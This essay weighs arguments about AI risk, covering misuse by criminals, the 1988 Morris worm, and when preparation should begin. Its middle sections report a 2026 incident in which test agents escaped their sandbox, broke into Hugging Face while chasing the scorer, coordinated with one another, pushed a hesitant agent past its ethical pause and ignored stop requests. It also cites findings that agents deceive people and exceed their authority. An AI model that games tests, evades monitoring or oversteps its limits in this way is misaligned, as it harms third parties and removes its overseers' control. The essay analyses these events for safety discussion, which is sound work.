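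The claim that AI has no goals *of its own* is harder to judge. Nearly all the thin goals in these experiments came from a person's instructions. Exceptions include the model's attraction to the useless key, which probably came from training, and the intermediate steps that agents work out for themselves. But no experiment described here found a model that carried a goal of its own from one task to the next and acted on it against its operators' wishes. The consistent rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found could be the beginnings of such a goal, or they could just be consistent answers.

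In the thick sense, the claim may well be true, and philosophers disagree about what would settle it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well, assuming it is rational. It argues that anyone who gives this view some credence should count models' apparent ability to refer to things by new names as some evidence that they have beliefs and desires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that a model's behaviour may be too disorganised for it to have them. If interpretationism is right, there is nothing more to having desires than this, and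 more capable and consistent agents will come to have them. On Searle's view, no improvement in behaviour could ever show that they had.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, dismiss the question of whether Stockfish wants to win as one about the meaning of a word. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether an AI system really wants anything affects what we should predict about it. That could be true of some predictions. A machine that cared about its own survival might resist shutdown even with no task to finish, while the incentive in Omohundro's argument disappears once the task is done. But a critic who expects a machine to accept shutdown mid-task because it has no desires still has to say which of the four premises requires desires.

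## Whether misuse and escape require a machine with goals of its own

If no AI system wants anything, the objection still depends on its second premise, that only a machine with goals of its own could cause the harm people fear. Misuse and escape test this premise differently, because in misuse a person already has the goal and uses the machine to reach it, while in an escape the machine does something nobody asked for.

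### What a criminal needs from an AI model

A criminal needs a model that can do the work and complies with the request. Companies train their models to refuse requests that look harmful, and this sometimes works. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But a user who is refused can try another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.

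Refusals also hinder people with good intentions, because finding a hole in a network is much the same work for an attacker as for the network's owner. Whether that work does harm depends on the person's intentions, which a model cannot verify. When Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it first turned to Anthropic's models, which refused a large part of the work. It then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

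### Documented misuse

Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have closed. OpenAI began publishing such reports in February 2024 and has since counted more than 40 networks of scammers, hackers and covert propagandists. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

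The worst cases became more serious as the models improved. In 2025, criminals used Anthropic's programming agent to extort money from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. That November, an AI developer disclosed that one attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion and left only the critical decisions to people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite this case in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, and say that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack. Their evidence ended in December 2025, seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

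Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. A spying operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Suspected members of a criminal group called ShinyHunters stole credentials for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also highlights two Chinese undergraduates whose agents found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

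People chose the targets in these operations and looked through what the agents had stolen. The agents needed goals only in the thin sense, and their users supplied those goals.

Some misuse requires even less of the machine. An image generator turns a description into a picture and then stops, without working around any obstacles. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speakers 80% of the time. Fraudsters have used such fakes to persuade executives to transfer millions.

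### Ordinary crime with a better tool

A critic can accept all this and reply that it is ordinary crime with a better tool. Police and computer security firms already deal with fraud and theft, and nobody needs a theory of hostile machines to understand those crimes.

Much of the evidence supports this description. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no new tactics in its cyber cases and no sign that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. The cases from early 2026 include romance scams and fake legal services, which Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* places among long-standing tactics. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that AI has mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or more numerous. They add that nobody can say how much of the recorded rise in attacks is due to AI, because some of the rise may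 come from better detection.

A tool can do much more harm without introducing a new kind of crime. Suppose that 10,000 people want to extort money from hospitals and one in a hundred has the skill, which gives 100 attackers. If AI raises that share to one in twenty and lets each attacker target four times as many hospitals, the number of attacks rises twentyfold, even if every attack uses a method that security experts have known about for years.

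Some evidence suggests that AI is lowering the skill needed for cyberattacks. Anthropic says that a politically motivated hacker, various criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic thinks investigators can no longer treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a government was behind it. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI probably played a secondary role in the rise in data theft, but that some of the thieves would have been unlikely to attack without it.

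The claim that AI only speeds up old methods also weakened in 2026. In May, Google identified an attacker with a program for exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Google believed AI had helped to develop the program, which would make this the first known case. The attacker planned to use it widely, but early discovery may have prevented this, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The full report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes a move from early experiments to use on an industrial scale. In June, OpenAI found what looked like a new propaganda tactic. According to its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the people behind it had invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Inventing supporters takes little skill, but AI makes it easier to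 invent them in large numbers.

All these reports are good evidence that serious misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because each company knows only about the misuse of its own products that it catches, and it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases. It also benefits from looking vigilant, just as OpenAI benefits from finding that its models gave criminals nothing new.

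Every case above, including the theft and fraud, is a long way from the catastrophe that people like Hubinger fear. A biological weapon would be much closer to it, and a person who wanted to make one could get help from a model with no goals of its own. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop novices.

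### The Morris worm

A machine could escape without a motive, even if nobody told it to. Programs went beyond what their programmers intended long before AI agents existed.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He wanted it to spread widely without slowing computers down or attracting attention, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have kept it out by making their computers falsely report that they had one, so Morris made the worm install another copy one time in seven even when a computer reported having it. He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same computer. A computer it reached 70 times would pick up about ten extra copies, and many machines slowed to a standstill.

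The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of those on the internet at the time, though the figure began as a rough guess. The court that heard Morris's appeal against his conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but it had clogged the network so badly that the instructions arrived too late.

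The worm had no desires, and at most it barely had a goal in the thin sense, because it could try another way into a computer when one failed. Morris also released it on purpose, whereas the agents of 2026 broke out of a closed test. His program still did far more than he intended, and he couldn't stop it, because he had chosen the wrong number.

An AI agent can work out methods that its developers never considered, whereas the worm could use only the methods that Morris had written into it and got no further where those failed. It is therefore harder to predict where a mistake in an agent's instructions or training will lead.

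### The breakout of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score well on the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI (2026) first explained the incident as a narrow goal taken too far, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and willing to go to extreme lengths. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting its models as overzealous, but Hugging Face, the victim, agreed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Forlini, Carreira had noticed that the agent only simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud services.

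Figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) support the same explanation. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. So the agents mostly misbehaved where honest methods seemed hopeless. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during training and that the training had rewarded it, which may have strengthened the habit.

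Ajeya Cotra and two other outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports that most of the agents that attacked were looking for information about the automatic scorer, because they expected it to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI says the scorer it was using made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company's systems. Early reports said the agents broke in to steal the answers, and Cotra had assumed the same before the investigation, but she reports that they already had a way to get them.

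The narrow goal of getting a passing score was enough for the agents to treat the limits around them as another obstacle, and none of this requires malice or a wish to be free.

### Negligence and weak defences

Newport blames OpenAI's negligence and compares the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

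Much of OpenAI's own account supports him. The company had not switched on the safeguards that protect its paying customers, and it later found that its customer setup could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. It also wasn't running its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning, which would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what that access meant.

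One of Newport's readers replied that companies have to test agents under these conditions because rivals and criminals will use them that way anyway. That is a good reason to run the test, but not to run it without a working alarm. The reader also mentioned similar escapes involving Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3. OpenAI had described another escape a day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It had paused an unreleased model that got out of its test environment and posted to the website GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

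Security specialists drew a narrower lesson. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said the test environment was plainly inadequate for such a model and that OpenAI should have cut it off from the internet completely. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy". Both spoke to IT Brew for *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*.

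Complete isolation would probably have prevented this incident, but it is much less useful for the agents companies sell, because customers want them to work online. OpenAI had also tested the environment beforehand without finding the weaknesses. An agent can keep looking for them as long as it runs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the one at Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Most of them led nowhere. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone will not stop such incidents as agents become more capable.

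These explanations are compatible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and its surroundings must give it the opportunity. Newport and the security specialists describe the opportunity, while OpenAI's first explanation concerns the tendency. Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but the same negligence with the chatbots of 2022 would not have led to anything similar.

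People often play the incident down by blaming negligence or bad security. Either explanation counts against the second premise, because it accepts that software without desires broke into a company. The third premise, that concern should wait until the source of a danger exists, does not help the critic either, because capable agents and careless operators already exist. Only the first premise, that no AI has goals of its own, survives these explanations, because neither requires an AI to have such goals.

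### Goals that no person set

One finding bears on the first premise. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began looking for information, access and other things that might help the group. No person had given them that aim. Cotra found agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. She says about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, formed teams, and 700 of them worked together on Hugging Face.

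The agents also took instructions from one another. One paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead, and it did, as if someone with authority had approved.

The agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. Some called the attack unethical and refused to join, and a few took steps to prevent the transfer of private data. They did not act like a single mind with a plan. OpenAI thinks the agents cooperated because it had trained agents to work together. If so, the group's aim came from training rather than from instructions or a plan carried over from earlier work. The attraction to the useless key in the maze experiment probably came from training too.

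The aim was also instrumental, since access and information were useful mainly for passing the test. A critic can therefore still defend the claim that AI has no goals *of its own*, but this is harder than it was in June, because it is no longer accurate to say that the agents only did what people told them to do.

### How far this was from a lasting loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. They define the necessary abilities, such as deceiving people and avoiding oversight, purely by a system's behavior and its effects, without assuming anything about whether the system is conscious. So even the most extreme outcome they consider doesn't depend on a machine that wants things as a person does. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause such a loss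 of control.

The July incident did not meet their definition. Hugging Face detected the agents and stopped them on its own systems. OpenAI halted the tests, deactivated the model most responsible and locked it away. But nobody at OpenAI was directing or restraining the agents for the first ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI's alarm did not sound until 19 July, and by the time it did, agents had gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

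The testing organisation METR had come close to predicting this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to remove. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The companies had volunteered for the study, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, so METR may not have learned about the worst cases.

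METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no agent, outside artificial experiments, that had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power. The July agents behaved the same way on a much larger scale.

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her personal view, is far more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. There is no agreed scale for this, so the figure mainly reflects how worried she is. Her forecast is more useful because events can test it. At the end of August 2026, she expected that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company. She also says the July agents were not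 trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game.

The incident is not evidence that a superintelligence exists. Two months after the breakout, Hubinger said the risk from present models is low, according to TheWrap.

The table gives the least that a machine would need for each kind of harm.

| Harm | Goal the machine needs | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud or abuse with fake images and voices | None | Yes, in many countries |
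| Theft or spying by agents that a person directs | Thin, supplied by the person | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 |
| A biological attack that a person prepares with AI's help | None | No known attack |
| A program spreading further than its author intended | None, or barely a thin one | Yes, in 1988 |
| Agents breaking their operators' limits to complete a task | Thin | Yes, in July 2026 |
| A lasting loss of control | Thin, but persistent and backed by much greater ability | No |
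| A machine attacking people out of hatred or a desire for freedom | Thick | No |

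## When preparation has to start

Criminals already use cloned voices for fraud and AI agents for theft, so nobody can put off concern about these harms on the grounds that their source does not exist yet. The third premise matters for harms that nobody has seen yet, such as a lasting loss of control over AI systems.

Stuart Russell answers the premise with an analogy. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, governments would start on a defence at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't tell in advance how long the work would take. When to start therefore depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the harm will come.

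In 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers used asteroids to argue nearly the opposite. A large impact could wipe out humanity, and large asteroids have hit Earth before, but governments spend little on preventing another impact because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. The two arguments are compatible, because Russell's asteroid is already on its way and theirs is only a possibility. Superintelligence is somewhere in between, because none is known to be on its way but several companies are trying to build one.

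Governments prepare even for asteroids that are only a possibility. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that threatened nobody, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The mission cost a little over $300 million, which is very little for a test of whether people can deflect an asteroid at all.

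### Preparation time

Preparation time is how long it takes to develop protection against a danger and put it in place. Waiting until a system exists is safe only if preparation time is no longer than the gap between the system's first appearance and the first serious harm.

Suppose protection takes six years to put in place and the first serious harm comes two years after the system appears. Work then has to start four years before the system exists. If the system appears in 2036, work has to start by 2032. If it is equally likely to appear at any time between 2030 and 2050, starting in 2032 is early enough in only 70% of cases. Covering all of them would mean starting in 2026.

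The gap can be very short, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their capabilities. Preparation time varies much more. A company can switch on a monitoring system in a day if it has already built one, but the European Union's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, took more than three years to come into force. Starting early can also cause problems. The European Commission drafted the Act before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

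According to the Korean news site iNews24, LeCun said at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying of dangerous AI in June 2023 that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". That works only if people recognise the danger in time and every developer then decides not to build it.

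His own hopes for the technology don't leave much time to prepare. At a conference in Geneva, while he was still at Meta, he said he hoped that within a decade people would learn to build systems that surpass human intelligence in most areas, according to ITC.ua's *All content on the Internet will be created by AI*. A decade from then would be around the mid-2030s.

### When early work is worth its cost

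Whether to start early also depends on whether early work helps. Suppose that preparing costs 20 units and would cut the loss from a danger from 1,000 units to 200, saving 800 if the danger arrives. If the chance of that is 10% and early work is fully effective, preparing saves 80 on average and costs 20, for an expected gain of 60.

But early work may be much less effective, because nobody knows the design of the system it is meant to protect against. If it is only 20% effective, the average saving is 16, and preparing loses 4. In general:

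expected gain = chance of the danger × effectiveness of early work × 800 − 20

Preparing breaks even when the chance multiplied by the effectiveness is 2.5%.

| Chance that the danger arrives | Effectiveness needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 2.5% | 100% |
| 1% | Preparing always loses |

These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. A larger possible loss or cheaper preparation would lower the break-even point.

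The formula compares preparing early with never preparing, but people who wait can still prepare later if there is time, and they will know the design by then. Suppose that late work is fully effective, costs the same 20, and is done only if the danger appears and there is still time to act. With a 10% chance of danger, waiting is worth 78 multiplied by the chance of being in time. Fully effective early work is worth 60, so waiting is better only if the chance of being in time is above 77%. If early work is only half as effective, it is worth 20, and waiting is better if that chance is above 26%.

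Two people can therefore agree on how likely and how bad a danger is and still disagree about when to start preparing. Some of the best-known arguments for waiting are about how effective early work would be. LeCun thinks engineers can't make a machine safe before they know how it works, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks most problems are easier to solve once people can see them.

### The turbojet comparison

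LeCun's main argument for this is a comparison with the turbojet. In the 2023 version that Taylor quotes, he imagined somebody asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?"

The history mostly supports LeCun, though his choice of 1930 is slightly awkward because the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet that January. Whittle first ran an engine in 1937, and the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. They concluded that repeated pressurisation had weakened the cabin, and later designers allowed for it. A safety committee in 1930 probably could not have prevented those crashes.

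A person in 1930 who wanted safe air travel in the 1950s could sensibly have paid for more research on metal fatigue and more accident investigation. Engineers had studied metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, when railway axles kept breaking, and Britain had had official air accident investigators since 1915. Both helped to make jets safe, and neither depended on knowing how a jet engine works.

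The comparison also assumes that people can learn from failures. The Comet crashes killed everyone on board, but the investigators, the manufacturer and the rest of the aviation industry were still there to fix the problem. The same has been true of every AI failure so far, but Hubinger and Russell fear one that would leave people unable to correct it. LeCun thinks such a failure won't happen, but the history of jets can't show that, because no jet could have caused one.

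Turbojets are also an example chosen with hindsight. Engineers never made hydrogen airships safe enough for passengers, and the airlines gave them up after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Anyone who predicted in 1910 that steady refinement would make them safe would have been wrong. LeCun could fairly reply that people stopped building these airships, as he expects people will stop building dangerous AI.

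LeCun's comments on the break-in at Hugging Face suggest that he sees more value in preparation than the turbojet argument allows. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling the recent incidents "totally preventable" and the test environments "leaky and horribly designed". If so, OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by putting protection in place beforehand. The idea of isolating untrusted software is also much older than language models. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Somebody has to write those standards and get companies to follow them, which takes time.

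LeCun's better argument for delay is that the field is building the wrong kind of machine, a view he repeated in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). If he is right, much of today's safety research may not apply to whatever replaces language models, but some of the older research might apply better. In his argument about shutdown, Omohundro assumed a machine that chooses its actions to bring about a specified outcome. The planning systems LeCun wants to build fit that description much more closely than language models do.

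### Waiting for a concrete problem

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson made the most detailed case for waiting. He asks people to imagine someone in the year 1000 trying to prevent nuclear war or social media addiction. He argues that setting up a research field then would have been absurd, because nobody knew anything useful about either problem. People who wait know more, and they can use their savings in the meantime. He thinks a field is worth building only shortly before anyone needs it.

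He adds that most problems first appear on a small scale. Each car crash is local and kills few people, so engineers can study real crashes and improve the cars. They can also analyse disasters that haven't happened, such as a particular pipe bursting in a nuclear plant, but they need a detailed design to do so.

The history of cars supports LeCun's argument, though it also shows how long this kind of learning can take. In his conversation with Manyika, he credits automatic emergency braking with cutting frontal collisions by 40%. That technology arrived more than a century after the first cars. Society could wait that long because no single crash could do it much damage.

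If human-level AI were to arrive all at once, at an unpredictable moment, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of its arriving next year would be about 0.5%. Hanson grants that this would be high enough to justify acting now. But he expects AI to advance through many small improvements, as most technologies have, so that people will see it coming. He put human-level AI at least a century away.

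That forecast has held up poorly. Hanson relied on the judgement of experienced researchers, who he said almost all agreed that nobody was close. Seven years later, general-purpose models prove famous theorems and write much of the software at the companies that build them. Critics can still doubt that human-level AI is near, but comparing today's researchers to people in the year 1000 is no longer credible.

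His view that progress is gradual has held up better. Models improved through greater scale and many separate changes, and researchers saw them cheat in minor ways before the summer of 2026. But gradual progress can still be fast. Cotra compared the July break-in with the cheating of six months earlier, and six months is a very short time to develop new protection.

Hanson thought that between a dozen and a hundred people working on the problem were enough to keep asking whether the time had come, and he suggested a system for tracking progress so that everyone else would know when to start. He was more worried about the far larger number of people who talked about AI risk in public. Enthusiasts have said for decades that it is time for space colonies, and he thinks people may ignore them when that becomes true. Early warnings about AI do carry this risk, but it comes from publicity, so it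 doesn't apply to research that nobody hears about.

In June 2022 Hanson added another argument for waiting. According to *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he concluded that many fears about AI are really fears of large long-term changes, similar to fears about immigration or about young people who reject tradition. That may be true of the worry that machines will gradually replace human values with their own, but it has little bearing on whether an agent will break into a company's computers.

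### Work that keeps its value

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted much of the case for waiting, although he was much more worried about AI than Hanson was. He called the problem nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who does specific research decades early may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, repeat what others would have done anyway, or struggle with something that later tools will make easy. Ord thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. In the example above, early work that was 10% effective would save 8 units on average and cost 20.

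Other early work gains value over time. Ord gives three examples: changing a movement's direction before it has gone too far the wrong way, learning skills that will be useful for decades, and recruiting people who will recruit others. He estimates that an hour spent on recruitment might lead to a hundred hours of work later. These investments are also safer, because trained people and money can go to whichever problem turns out to matter.

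He also mentions one reason to start specific research early, though he is less sure of it. Some research has to happen in stages, as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next. If each result depends on the one before, hiring ten times as many researchers in the last year can't make up for nine lost years.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to prepare early that rests on not knowing when the danger will come. Each person's work will matter a great deal if it comes in five years, when only a few people will have worked on the problem, but one more person will make little difference if it comes in thirty, when thousands may have. The paper concludes that society may be preparing too little for the possibility that AI comes soon, even if that is unlikely, because there would be no time to catch up later.

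In 2014, Ord was planning for a danger he thought was decades away. In the survey he used, the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. More recent advice assumes much less time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if the critical period is two to ten years away, and that direct work achieves most towards the shorter end of that range. On that view, much of the specific research Ord would have postponed should start now.

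### How early safety research turned out

In 2015 Scott Alexander's readers told him that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he would have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box. Alexander gave only about a 50% chance that useful research on AI goals was possible so early. But he argued that researchers could already identify problems that would affect many designs, and he described three. The systems of 2025 and 2026 make it possible to check some of these claims.

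One was that a machine trained with rewards might tamper with the reward instead of doing its job. He recalled a program that was supposed to evolve better code but instead evolved code that gave itself a huge score. This was a good prediction, since OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Alexander's second problem was that someone might control a machine by threatening it with an enormous but very unlikely punishment, much as Pascal's wager uses the threat of hell. This has played no evident part in the incidents of 2025 and 2026. The third was that a machine might take orders too literally, for example by destroying all life to bring peace. So far this has mattered less than he expected, because language models usually understand what people mean.

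Other researchers were working on the first problem at about the same time. *Timeline of AI safety* lists "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", from 2016, as a landmark paper. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. The paper called this "reward hacking". Developers still use the term, and ten years later they have no reliable fix for the problem.

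The clearest success came in 2017, when Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested a way to train machines for tasks whose goals are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program playing a game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better. A second program learned to predict people's choices, and the first was then trained to act in ways the second predicted people would prefer. In 2022 OpenAI used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn its language models into assistants that follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. In Seoul, LeCun said that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. This method is one of the main ways to do that, and its inventors tested it five years before ChatGPT.

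A critic can reply that companies would have invented something similar anyway, because customers want assistants that follow instructions. The method also helped make chatbots a commercial success, which drew more money into the race that many safety researchers fear. Some early safety work may therefore have brought the danger closer, a possibility that the simple formula above leaves out.

Some early preparation clearly failed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent years on the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision-making. In 2020 it announced that the main research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and it later turned to public communication and policy. Very little of its mathematics has been used to train or monitor language models.

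This record fits Ord's view fairly well. Early researchers were better at naming problems than at solving them, and their most useful method was one they could test on the machines they already had. But the record doesn't support the claim that nothing useful can be done before the design is known. A few successes can't show that early work as a whole was worthwhile, but if one idea in ten ends up in nearly every chatbot, the other nine don't have to succeed for the work to be worthwhile.

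### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for both sides of this dispute. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars would do to cities and the air, whole economies relied on them.

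The early part of the dilemma supports Hanson, because the commission looked ahead but worried about the wrong thing. The later part weakens the case for waiting, because it means that preparation can take longer once a technology is widely used. A rule that would take a year to introduce while few people use a technology might take ten once industries depend on it. Technology companies that have committed trillions of dollars to future leases and orders would resist a rule that left their data centres idle.

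Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, watching for mistakes, and keeping other options open, rather than trying to forecast better. This advice is useful even to someone who has no idea when superintelligence will arrive. For example, a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that it has let anyone download. A hospital that keeps staff who can work without AI can switch off a faulty system.

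### Scarce attention

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to speculation about future technology for a different reason. In "If and Then", a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology, he criticised a common pattern of argument. A writer begins by saying that if a technology lets people live for centuries, society will face hard questions. A few sentences later, the writer drops the "if" and says society has to answer those questions now. Nordmann thought this wastes scarce ethical attention on futures that may never come, instead of using it on developments already under way.

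Some writing about superintelligence is so vivid that readers can easily forget how many separate guesses went into it. The picture of mid-2030 in *AI 2027* is an example. Richards and colleagues object to the attention superintelligence gets, because governments pass only a limited number of laws each year and rules meant for a rogue superintelligence could get in the way of other aims. Restricting the release of open models, for instance, might make it harder to prevent monopolies.

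The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that refusing to discuss speculative cases would leave society unprepared when one unexpectedly became real. She also argued that the attention a possibility gets should depend on what is at stake as well as how likely it is. The calculation above takes both into account. A danger with a 10% chance may deserve some money even though its estimated probability stays at 10% throughout.

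Nordmann's objection is therefore a good reason to keep speculative work in proportion and to prefer work that also helps with present problems. Richards and colleagues likewise favour research on detecting unintended manipulative behaviour in AI systems, because it would be useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. The objection has little force against work on the misuse or escape of today's agents, which doesn't depend on speculation about future AI.

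### Waiting for warning signs

Someone who doesn't want to prepare for everything can decide in advance what would change their mind. Richards and colleagues proposed a version of this, arguing that a rogue AI could drive humanity extinct only after passing several "natural checkpoints" that people would notice. It would need an economy that could run without people, from mines and power plants to chip factories and data centres, because otherwise killing everyone would cut off its own support. It might also need control of weapons of mass destruction. They counted the growth of AI's infrastructure as another checkpoint under human control, because people have to build the data centres.

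In 2015, Motherboard's *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI* set a much lower bar for when to start preparing. It was written by an AI graduate researcher who had just spent a week failing to make a language program handle sentences containing the word "and". The essay argued that preparing for general AI was "virtually impossible" because serious researchers were not trying to build it and nobody knew what it would look like. The need to prepare might become pressing, it argued, once work on the prerequisites for general AI became serious and fruitful.

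The table shows how these signs, and the one that Hanson said would change his view of intelligence, stood in late 2026.

| Proposed by | Sign | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard, 2015 | Work towards general AI becomes serious and fruitful | Yes |
| Hanson, 2019 | One innovation makes a system far better at a stroke | Not clearly; many changes added up |
| Richards and colleagues, 2023 | AI's infrastructure expands greatly | Yes, though people are building it |
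| Richards and colleagues, 2023 | Governments build autonomous weapons of mass destruction | No publicly known case |
| Richards and colleagues, 2023 | Machines run the whole chain of production | No |

The time to prepare has already come by the standard of the 2015 essay, but mostly hasn't by the standards of 2023. Robots still lag far behind software, as Richards and colleagues expected. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

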